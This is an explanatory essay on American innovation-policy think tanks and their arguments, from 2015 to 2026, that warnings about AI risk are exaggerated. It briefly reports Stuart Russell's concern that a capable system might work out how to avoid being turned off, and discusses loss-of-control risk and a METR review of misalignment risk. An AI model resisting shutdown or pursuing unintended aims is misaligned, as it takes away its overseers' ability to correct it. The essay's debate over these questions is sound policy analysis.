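# Innovation-policy think tanks and the debate over AI risk, 2015 to 2026

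## The institutes and the AI risks in dispute

Innovation-policy think tanks are research and advocacy institutes that judge public policy mainly by its effect on technological innovation. Since 2015, several American ones have advised members of Congress, state legislators and federal agencies on warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Their analysts have mostly held that the warnings are exaggerated, or that the laws proposed in response would do more harm than the risks. AI safety researchers, civil-rights advocates and some legislators disagree, though often with different risks in mind. In 2015 the argument was about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and took place largely in debates and essays, but by 2026 it was about the wording of federal bills.

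### What a think tank does

A think tank does policy research and tries to get officials to use it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) lists among its activities research reports, op-eds, conferences, official testimony, media interviews and direct advice to policymakers. Think tanks also answer official requests for comment and put out short press statements when an agency or court acts.

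Institutes often make the same argument through several of these channels. In March 2025 the Abundance Institute (2025), a think tank in Utah, responded to a federal request for ideas on the AI Action Plan, a strategy the White House was then preparing. Neil Chilson, who wrote the institute's comment with Josh Smith, testified before one House subcommittee on 1 April and another on 2 April. At the second hearing Chilson (2025) urged policymakers to clear old regulatory barriers and to resist "the impulse to raise new ones". His written statement cited both the previous day's testimony and the March comment in a footnote.

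A trade association does much of the same work as a think tank, but for its members. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) classes it as a business league, an association of persons with a common business interest that exists to promote that interest and may lobby for it. A lobbying firm is an ordinary company that clients pay to press their case. A think tank has no members or clients in this sense, and its analysts present their arguments as their own, although corporations help fund some institutes.

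Several of the institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits how much they may lobby. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, attempts to influence legislation may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities unless it opts for a separate set of rules. The IRS counts it as lobbying when a charity contacts legislators, or urges the public to do so, to support or oppose legislation. It does not count educational meetings and materials, or approaches to executive agencies about their own decisions, so a comment on the AI Action Plan is not lobbying under this rule. The Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* adds that truly educational material may express a view on a bill without counting as a lobbying expense.

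Think tanks do much of their work well before any bill is introduced. In 1992, the journalist William Greider called this "deep lobbying". People with an agenda work on a subject for years before it becomes a visible political debate, and by then they have helped define the problem.

### The institutes and their people

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. He had previously worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats. ITIF is nonpartisan and friendly to business, including large corporations, but it is not libertarian. It supports public funding for research and an active industrial strategy. In its statement of principles, ITIF describes innovation as "almost always a force for good". Its Center for Data Innovation handles much of its work on AI.

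Daniel Castro, who founded that center, became president of ITIF on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). He had joined in 2007, and his publications include *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, a 2023 guide for policymakers drafting or assessing AI rules. Atkinson is now a senior fellow. According to ITIF's profile page *Robert D. Atkinson*, he spoke in October 2026 against the motion that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and published the essay "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains" the same month.

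The Mercatus Center is older and more academic. Richard Fink, an economist, started it at Rutgers University in 1977 and took it to George Mason University in Virginia in 1980. According to its *History and Timeline*, the center adopted its present name in 1999 under Tyler Cowen, who is now its faculty director. Its scholars work in the free-market tradition of the economists F. A. Hayek and James Buchanan.

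Adam Thierer spent twelve years at Mercatus and is the best-known theorist in the group. His phrase "permissionless innovation", also the title of a book, means that, by default, people may try new technologies without prior approval. Since 2022 he has worked at the R Street Institute in Washington, where he is a resident senior fellow (R Street Institute, *Adam Thierer*). Former employees of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, founded R Street in June 2012. R Street is center-right, favoring free markets and "limited, effective government", and has staff in several states, including California and Texas.

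The Abundance Institute, the newest of the group, is also market-oriented and concentrates on AI and energy. Its LinkedIn profile gives 2024 as the founding year and Salt Lake City as the headquarters. Its founder and chief executive, Christopher Koopman, takes the lightly regulated World Wide Web of the 1990s as his model. He described the institute in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* as an advocate for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet".

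TechFreedom is a small libertarian-leaning institute in Washington. Its president, Berin Szóka, founded it in 2010, according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, an entry in a database of advocacy groups, gives the founding year as 2011. The institute describes the future as a process of trial and error and asks for simple rules that address clear harms.

The Foundation for American Innovation began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its current name in April 2023. It is on the political right, but according to its *About* page, staff may openly disagree with one another and the organization generally takes no positions of its own. A paper by one of its fellows is therefore weak evidence of what the others think.

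Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched the Institute for Progress, which works with both parties, in January 2022. Its launch statement, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Institute for Progress* (2022), promised faster scientific and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The institute's publications reflect the second aim as well as the first. In August 2026, it issued 23 recommendations on how the government should prepare for AI that automates AI research, and in October it published a plan to widen the American lead over China in AI.

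These organizations are less separate than their number suggests. Koopman directed the technology policy program at Mercatus, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. Watney held fellowships at both Mercatus and R Street, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*. Thierer and Szóka both worked at the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and Szóka told InsideSources that he started TechFreedom because the foundation had closed. These ties are not improper, but when four institutes make the same argument to a legislature, their agreement may reflect one school of thought rather than four independent judgments.

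### Which risks

"AI risk" covers at least four different worries.

Bias and privacy are problems with AI systems already in use. An employer that trains a hiring model on its own past decisions may build past discrimination into the model, and a company or police force can use AI to track people on a scale that human staff could not.

The dispute over job loss is about how fast it will happen and whether new work will replace the old. Atkinson took the optimistic side in January 2018 in written testimony to the Little Hoover Commission, which advises California's governor and legislature. *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson 2018) contrasts an ITIF estimate that at most about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation by 2024 with a well-known Oxford figure of 47 percent over twenty years. Atkinson argued that companies pass on most of their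 savings from automation as lower prices, and that customers spend the difference on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

Misuse is the use of a working AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a weapon. Because the system does what its user wants, the remedies concern who has access, what the system will refuse to do, and how well the developer guards it against theft.

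Loss of control is the worry that a very capable system will pursue aims its developers did not intend, and that people will be unable to correct it or switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, has the most pessimistic view. It expects a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, to wipe out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect. It wants governments to build an internationally coordinated "off switch" for AI development.

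AI risks differ in severity as well as kind. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, though each bill sets its own threshold. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misuse could be catastrophic. Most discussion of existential risk from AI is about loss of control, though an engineered pandemic might also be an existential risk.

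The distinctions matter because evidence about one worry seldom applies to another. Two centuries of employment history are relevant to AI's effect on jobs, but not to whether engineers can control a machine smarter than they are. Similarly, a good law against biased hiring software would not help prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

Political camps still form around particular risks. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three: existential-risk proponents, represented by MIRI; "accelerationists", who want AI developed without restraint, represented by the investor Marc Andreessen; and critical scholars, who put present harms such as surveillance and racial bias first. They concluded that each camp describes AI's course as more or less fixed and so narrows the choice of policies. Existential-risk proponents push for centralized control, accelerationists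 reject regulation, and some critical scholars doubt that reform can work at all. The comparison rests on one manifesto-like text per camp, which is weak evidence for claims about whole movements. The accelerationist label also fits the innovation-policy institutes only loosely. Andreessen's manifesto describes regulators as obstacles to progress, whereas ITIF's principles allow regulation that meets a reasonable public aim with the least possible harm to innovation.

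### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that one description of the problem, and hence one remedy, seems natural. In his 2018 testimony, for example, Atkinson told the commission that the United States had entered the "Rising Panic" phase of a recurring cycle of fear about new technology. He and others call this reaction a technopanic because they think it is out of proportion. If the problem is panic, it makes sense to stay calm until it passes and protect the technology in the meantime. Atkinson advised policymakers not to "take steps to slow down AI progress" and to use AI much more within government. A commissioner who saw AI as untested machinery could have used the same facts to ask for inspections.

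Atkinson supported his view of jobs with labor-market data, and he wanted governments to do much more for displaced workers. But he stretched his framing too far when he treated the entrepreneur Elon Musk's warning of an existential threat as part of the same panic as the forecasts of mass unemployment. Labor data were no evidence against Musk's warning, so Atkinson relied on quotations from skeptical academics and on his own prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer with intelligence equivalent to a human's. He said the arrival of AGI within the next century was about as likely as an asteroid destroying the earth. That prediction looks far too confident given that, eight years later, another innovation-policy institute was advising the government on AI that does AI research.

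### How to tell whether an institute changed a law

Think tanks often claim credit for policy decisions. ITIF's list of its achievements includes an executive order on AI from President Trump, which ITIF describes as "reflecting" the Center for Data Innovation's advocacy for more federal support of the AI industry. The order may reflect that advocacy, but companies, officials and other institutes wanted federal support too. Four tests help to assess such claims.

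Timing is the easiest test to apply. The institute must have made its argument before the legislators or officials settled their position, which is often well before the vote. A report that appears after a governor has announced a veto cannot have caused the veto. But timing cannot establish influence, because a busy institute will have published something before almost every decision in its field.

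Matching text is better evidence, but only if the match is distinctive. Phrases such as "light-touch regulation" are common throughout Washington. An unusual definition, a specific number or an odd sequence of exemptions is less likely to match by coincidence. The lack of a citation proves little either way. The Abundance Institute, for example, stated in its filing on the AI Action Plan that the government could reuse the contents without attribution.

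Access means that the institute's people could reach decision-makers, whether through testimony, private briefings, advisory posts or former colleagues on a legislator's staff. ITIF has had plenty of access. Atkinson has testified before Congress more than thirty times and has held advisory appointments under five presidents, and in autumn 2025 ITIF ran a seminar series on emerging technologies exclusively for congressional and federal staff. Access gives an institute a chance to influence officials, but officials also invite witnesses who already agree with them, so the influence may run the other way.

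The hardest test of an institute's influence is ruling out other explanations. AI companies lobby directly, governors worry about employers leaving the state, parties hold firm views on regulation, and nearly everyone in Washington worries about China. If these pressures would have produced the same law anyway, the institute added little. Some of the institutes now hold themselves to this standard. In *The Think Tank New Breed*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, Watney and Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation discussed "counterfactual policy impact", the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, so the best available substitute is testimony from the decision-makers, especially when sharing the credit is against their interest.

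### How to tell whether a concern gained credibility

A bill's passage or failure does not by itself show whether officials came to take a risk seriously. A governor may veto a bill and endorse the worry behind it in the same letter, and a legislature may pass an AI law that leaves out the most contested risk.

Hearings are one sign of how seriously legislators take a concern about AI. It is some evidence if a committee invites people who hold the concern, and stronger evidence if members of both parties ask about it when witnesses came to discuss something else. Official reports show whether a government's own staff give a risk a chapter with evidence and recommendations, or mention it only to set it aside. The definitions in bills are the most exacting measure, because legislators have to agree on them word by word. If a bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers an AI system that escapes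 its developer's control, its sponsors have accepted loss of control as a matter for law. If a committee then removes that clause but keeps the one on weapons, the concern has lost support even though the bill has advanced.

The opponents' behavior is also evidence. When an institute that used to call a risk science fiction proposes its own reporting rule for it, the argument has moved from whether the risk deserves a policy to which policy to adopt.

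## ITIF's superintelligence debate and Luddite Award, 2015 to 2016

In 2015 ITIF was calling the risk from superintelligence science fiction, but it entered the debate by inviting several people who took the risk seriously to a panel in Washington on 30 June. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF cited warnings from Elon Musk and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, listed that year's films about digital villains and asked whether the sky was really falling.

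### The panel of June 2015

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said the answer depended on what researchers did next. InsideSources reported his argument that powerful machines must be "value-aligned" with people, or they could be dangerous, especially if they worked out how to avoid being turned off. Russell expected alignment to be difficult, partly because people disagree about values and so cannot easily specify the right goals for a machine. He compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, where damage can become irreversible. If the same is true of AI, engineers cannot wait for the first serious failure and then fix it.

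Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, said that if people thought AI had even a five percent chance of wiping out the human race, "that would be a huge frickin' deal." The argument works even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the loss would be total, but it needs some basis for the five percent, which Soares offered only as a supposition. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" he said, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He objected that the field spent billions of dollars a year making machines more capable and very little time making them conform to human goals.

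Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon doubted that researchers would ever combine language, planning and other separate skills in one machine. She said every technology carries some danger, even a hair dryer, but she wanted more money for research on building protections into AI. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, did not trust his own profession to decide alone. "We are an arrogant crew," he said, and suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants explain the social implications of their work.

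Atkinson wanted to double or triple AI research, which he expected to cure diseases and reduce poverty. He scolded the other panelists for suggesting to policymakers and the media that "we could all die", and accused some of them of Luddism. But he agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way, according to ITIF's own summary, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* He objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he thought could cut off research funding or cause a backlash.

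The panelists agreed more than the event's title suggested. Their estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they broadly supported safety research. They were not a neutral sample, however. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell and Veloso both held grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, and that Russell sat on its board.

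The dispute was mainly over whether to warn the public. Atkinson's objection applies even to true warnings of catastrophe, since those may also frighten legislators. To justify his objection, he had to show that the warnings were baseless.

### The award and the reply

On 21 December 2015, ITIF named ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for obstructing innovation, and invited the public to vote online. The award is named after Ned Ludd, whose followers smashed mechanized looms in early nineteenth-century England. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern neo-Luddites wield "bad ideas", which it considered more powerful than sledgehammers. The first entry on the list was "Alarmists tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse." Six of the ten entries were government actions, such as state limits on automatic license plate readers.

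The alarmists included Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking. ITIF had sided with Musk's car company, Tesla, in its 2014 Luddite Award, which went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas for preventing Tesla from selling directly to consumers (The Kurzweil Library, *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'*, 2015).

Atkinson accepted that people could debate whether AI would ever become fully autonomous, but he wrote that it "should not be debatable" that this future was "more like a century than a decade" away, which made it premature to worry. Price (2015) quoted the passage at length in the Guardian article *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*. Atkinson added that a continued campaign against AI could dry up all research funding except money "for how to control, rather than enable AI", because no legislator would want to be known as godfather of the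 technology that destroyed the human race. By December he was calling the worry behind safety work premature, although he had said in June that such work should be happening now.

Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They first objected to the label "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda of making AI beneficial, they wrote, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had both seen that superhuman machines could be a problem. They argued that "the word has lost its meaning" if it applied to such people, along with Gates and Musk.

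That refutes the insult, but a fear is not well founded just because prestigious people hold it. Russell and Tegmark also said the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research", an assurance that did not last. In 2023 Tegmark's institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and MIRI now wants governments to build an off switch for AI development. Atkinson was wrong to call these people Luddites in 2015, but he was right that their warnings could lead to demands to slow AI development.

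ITIF separately nominated advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". According to Gizmodo Australia, ITIF argued that robots would spare soldiers' lives and might reduce civilian casualties if they could engage only known enemy combatants. Russell and Tegmark replied that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had not harmed biology, chemistry or American security.

Russell and Tegmark had a stronger answer on superintelligence. In surveys, AI researchers' estimates of when it would arrive ranged from "never" to "not very far off", so the date was debatable. Even a distant date was no reason to wait, because the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer. Atkinson had estimated when the machines would arrive without estimating how long people would need to learn to control them. Russell and Tegmark also called self-awareness a red herring. Atkinson had written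 about Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, "becoming self-aware", but the machine that Russell described in June was dangerous because it had the wrong goals, whether or not it was conscious.

They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. Their main example was the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory that Musk was helping to fund. They expected control failures to harm the field more than warnings would, because an accident like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research.

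On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27 percent of the vote. In the announcement, Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he now accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse.

The vote does not measure public opinion. Nearly 1,600 people voted in the previous year's SurveyMonkey poll, according to HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'*. With a similar turnout, fewer than 450 would have chosen the AI alarmists.

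The award succeeded as publicity. The Guardian, Gizmodo and IBTimes UK covered the nominations, as did VentureBeat in *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite*. Bolton (2016) reported the result for the Independent in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, and City A.M. reported it to British business readers in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*. Several writers thought the label absurd. One of them, Patel, nevertheless agreed in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'* that an AI apocalypse was far off and that open letters about it fed public fear. Atkinson's claim that the danger was distant could therefore persuade people who rejected his name-calling.

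*Spike those "Luddite" Awards* (ACM Ubiquity, February 2016) criticized the prize more harshly, comparing it with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used in the 1970s and 1980s to shame supposedly wasteful spending, often on research. It argued that the honest way to answer a distorted worry is to point out its errors.

### The five "myths" of June 2016

Atkinson did so at greater length that summer in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (2016). He wrote that AI systems are tools in the service of humans, "no different than shovels or tractors." He listed five myths, about job loss, mental decline, the end of privacy, bias, and, last, extinction, and set a "reality" against each. In a July version for HuffPost, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, he named some of the people he was answering and noted that the White House was about to hold a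 discussion of AI's social and economic effects.

Atkinson rejected the claim that AI will destroy most jobs. He predicted that it would raise productivity modestly and have no effect on the overall number of jobs or on unemployment. He argued that virtually all AI was "narrow", meaning that it did one thing well, so it could not replace many workers. Even if AI were more capable, he argued, people would spend the savings elsewhere, which would create other work. He made this second argument again in his 2018 testimony. It has a long history in economics, but it is weaker if machines can also do the new jobs. Atkinson relied on the narrowness of AI to rule that out.

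**AI will make us stupid.** The writer Nicholas Carr and others feared that people who depend on automation will lose the skills they need when it fails. Atkinson replied that some skills would lapse, as horse riding did after the car, and that AI systems would make fewer errors than people because "otherwise they will not be used". That assumes buyers can measure the errors and care about them more than cost. His reply also doesn't address the risk that a system with a better average record than a human operator could still leave nobody able to take over in an emergency.

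**AI will destroy our privacy.** Atkinson gave the "reality" as AI having no effect on privacy, but in the text beneath it he made the weaker claim that the threat was "little greater" than from other data systems. He wrote that existing privacy rules would still apply and that Congress could forbid agencies to collect particular data. Privacy would then depend on legislators keeping the rules adequate, which is a reason for them to listen to the critics.

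Atkinson called it a myth that AI will enable bias and abuse. "Myth" was the wrong word, because he granted that a system may discriminate when it relies on real-world data that reflect bias. He argued that such systems are in most cases less biased than human decision-makers. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a biased hiring model rejects, and only testing can show which systems are better than the people they replace.

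Atkinson rejected the claim that smart machines will take over. He wrote that people would be lucky if machines ever became clever enough to make them a sandwich. He argued that gains in chip performance were slowing, that progress outside deep learning was modest, and that computers were highly unlikely ever to match human "intellectual capacity, imagination, or adaptability". (Deep learning trains networks of simple units, loosely inspired by the brain, on large amounts of data.) He added that any human-level machines would stay under control, "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe". This assumes that developers will know beforehand whether a machine is safe, which Russell and Soares had questioned.

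Atkinson's remedy for all five was to accelerate AI and deal with risks "if and when they arise", a rule he called the innovation principle. The rule is dangerous when applied to extinction, which nobody can deal with after it happens. It is reasonable for biased software, but it would have government act as soon as someone documents the bias. Putting both on one list of myths hid that difference. Atkinson also recommended more research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent", as he had at the panel.

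### The predictions in December 2026

The funding collapse that Atkinson warned of did not happen. More than 140 AI startups raised €904 million in the third quarter of 2016, according to CB Insights figures cited in the Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). Only the previous quarter had been higher, so the two best quarters to that point both came after the award. Ten years later, Asianet Newsable reported on a building boom in which AI facilities account for about three quarters of the growth in data centers' electricity use (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). These figures leave out public research grants, and private investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but there has been no general shortage of money for AI.

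His claims about what machines could not do have fared just as badly. In 2018 Atkinson was still telling California's Little Hoover Commission that AI "can't and won't" make the kinds of complex decisions a three-year-old can. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The leading systems are also broad. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines.

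Atkinson's doubt about imagination has also proved wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounted in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The advances came largely from deep learning, the one area Atkinson had exempted when he called progress modest.

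Two of his predictions have held up so far. Superintelligence did not arrive within a decade of the award, and AI has not destroyed most jobs. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026), a small number for a country of America's size.

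Atkinson also predicted that AI would leave overall employment unchanged, which is less certain. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios (November 2026) reported that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the country than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers blamed a lack of hiring more than layoffs and named AI as a possible cause, but they did not establish that it was one. Atkinson's argument about recycled savings may still prove right, but it can no longer rely on AI being narrow.

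The date of superintelligence is also unsettled, although "more like a century than a decade" now looks like a poor estimate. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. Both dates are closer to a decade after 2015 than to a century after it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of reaching a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg (November 2026) in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

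Nobody can yet say whether people would keep control of such machines. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This gives little support to Atkinson's promise that developers would ensure safety before they built human-level machines, because the present margin of safety comes largely from not having built them yet.

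### Effect on officials

The award does not appear to have changed any legislation. In 2014 Atkinson had hoped the prize would press lawmakers to repeal the bans on Tesla's sales, but the AI nomination did not target a statute. Before anyone had drafted a bill, ITIF was trying to keep concern about AI risk from becoming respectable.

ITIF also took the argument to the government in July 2016. *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Castro and New 2016) urged officials not to succumb to "alarmist narratives" about AI, including the idea that it was an existential threat. The White House received 161 responses to its request for comment, including one from MIRI.

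The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out in October. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" and that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. ITIF could welcome both statements, and its filing came early enough to have contributed. But the report attributed its timeline to a consensus among private-sector experts, and its reasoning differed from Atkinson's. It held that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and it advised investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges. Soares's institute, MIRI, liked that advice, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very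 promising".

The government did not follow ITIF on the other supposed myths. Its October report had a chapter on fairness, safety and governance, and in a follow-up on automation the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom the changes would disadvantage. Bias may have been the more pressing issue for opponents of regulation, because the Mercatus Center's review of public comments to the White House found that fears of discrimination and social inequality had inspired the most restrictive proposals.

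Atkinson and his colleagues continued to make their case, Castro before a Senate committee in 2017 and Atkinson in an essay published by the European Investment Bank in *Don't fear AI* (2019). Among AI researchers, the subject was becoming easier to discuss. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account published about a year after the award, described the meeting as partly a coming-out party for safety research. One of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on discussing it. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety work from his professor, then learned that the professor had also been studying it in secret.

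## The argument that fear of AI is a technopanic

Opponents of AI regulation also argued that people have panicked over new technologies many times, that those panics passed, and that fear of AI is probably another one. Unlike Atkinson's forecasts about what machines could not do, which have held up poorly, this argument did not depend on predicting what machines could do. Thierer developed the technopanic theory while writing about pornography, privacy and hackers, and he and others later applied it to AI.

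### Thierer's theory of panics

Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) drew on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's work in the 1970s on "moral panics", in which the press, politicians and experts treat a group or activity as a threat to society. A technopanic is a moral panic about a technology. According to Thierer, people first demonize the technology and then try to control it.

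Thierer took the structure of the underlying argument from Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation. Its premises are that a situation is frightening and that a certain action will bring it about, and it concludes that nobody should take that action. His example was the claim that violent video games make children violent, so children should not play them. He raised four objections. Researchers dispute whether the games cause violence at all. A child's upbringing or mental state may explain the behavior instead. Children react differently to the same game. And even if some games harm some children, parents can screen their children's games, so a government ban does not follow.

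These are good questions to ask about any warning, but Thierer went further and treated such appeals to fear as fallacies or myths. A warning not to drink bleach is also an appeal to fear, and judging whether it is sound requires checking its premises against evidence about bleach.

Thierer called the exaggeration behind a panic "threat inflation", which the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall had defined as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Thierer had good examples. In July 1995, *Time* ran a cover story on online pornography that relied on a study by Martin Rimm of Carnegie Mellon, who had reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted it in the debate that led to the Communications Decency Act. In 2011,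 an Illinois terrorism center reported a cyberattack on a local water utility, supposedly from Russia. Federal investigators found that a contractor had logged in while traveling there, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason.

Both alarms collapsed because people checked and found evidence about Rimm's methods and about the pump. A general theory of panic could not have provided that evidence.

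Thierer also objected to phrases such as "privacy Chernobyl", because even the worst data breach poses no direct threat to life or health. That was a fair criticism of privacy campaigners, but it does not apply to people who warn that AI could kill on a large scale. They may be wrong about the probability, but the harm they describe is a direct threat to life.

He gave six causes of panic. Adults distrust what the young enjoy, and they remember the past as better than it was. Bad news sells. Advocacy groups, security vendors and rival companies profit from fear. Intellectuals look down on popular tastes, and people tend to think that media influence others more than themselves. These causes reinforce one another in what he called a fear cycle. He listed four harms: suspicion between citizens, distrust of institutions that repeatedly raise false alarms, neglect of more serious risks, and government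 control of information.

Thierer was much less sure why panics end. He suggested that people may adapt, a new fear may displace the old one, or journalists may lose interest, but he left the question for future research. The answer affects whether the original warning should count as a false alarm. It should if the fear faded because the danger was imaginary, but not if somebody dealt with the danger or people got used to living with the harm.

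### The privacy panic cycle

Castro and his colleague Alan McQuinn drew the idea as a four-stage curve in ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015). In "Trusting Beginnings", few people use a technology and few worry about it, until privacy advocates raise the alarm. In "Rising Panic", journalists and politicians spread the fear until it peaks at the "Height of Hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", people use the technology and see its benefits. By "Moving On", most people are no longer afraid. Atkinson relied on this cycle in his 2018 testimony in California.

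Castro and McQuinn's main historical cases were the portable camera, the transistor and RFID tags (small radio labels that identify goods). They also described the harm that panics do. Seven in ten consumers had said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a head-mounted computer, and American officials had delayed smart electricity meters partly because privacy advocates objected.

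Castro's slides for the report's launch, *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), use as their evidence on RFID a count of articles about RFID and privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. The count measures attention rather than harm, and it cannot show whether the articles were mistaken.

The camera does not fit the theory well. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, helped write "The Right to Privacy" amid the alarm over cheap Kodak cameras. According to *Baker*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the former National Security Agency lawyer Stewart Baker blamed America's patchwork of privacy laws on that kind of panic. He meant this as a criticism, but if he was right, the fear of cameras helped to produce rules and did not just fade away. Complaints also help to form the social norms that, as Castro and McQuinn themselves observed, "dissuade many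 practices that are feasible but undesirable".

Thierer praised the report but wrote in a Technology Liberation Front blog post, *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), that it avoided the question of which privacy harms would be serious enough to justify alarm. "Certainly there must be something that deserves special concern," he added, and he counted himself among those who had not done enough to identify it. He also raised the point at the launch, according to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015). Castro answered that privacy groups should concentrate on harms that had already happened. Another panelist worried that the government would use the report to excuse its own privacy violations.

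*Privacy Panic Cycle*, a post on the Canadian legal blog Slaw, accepted that such panics are common but not that they are always baseless. It proposed a more practical test, comparing a new technology's risks with those of existing technology. This works well for a camera or a radio tag but is harder for superintelligence, which has no close predecessor.

### From privacy to AI

In November 2016, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, urged Congress and the administration to make AI a priority (Hagemann 2016, *2017 Policy Priorities*). He began with *Westworld*, a television series about lifelike robots in an amusement park, and suggested that the puzzle of consciousness was a key source of confusion about AI. The Niskanen Center recommended industry self-regulation and public funding for research on AI's social and economic effects, and it opposed any single mandatory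 safety standard. Correcting the confusion about consciousness would not have answered Russell and Tegmark, who had called self-awareness a red herring almost a year earlier, though Hagemann may have been right about why the public pictures conscious robots.

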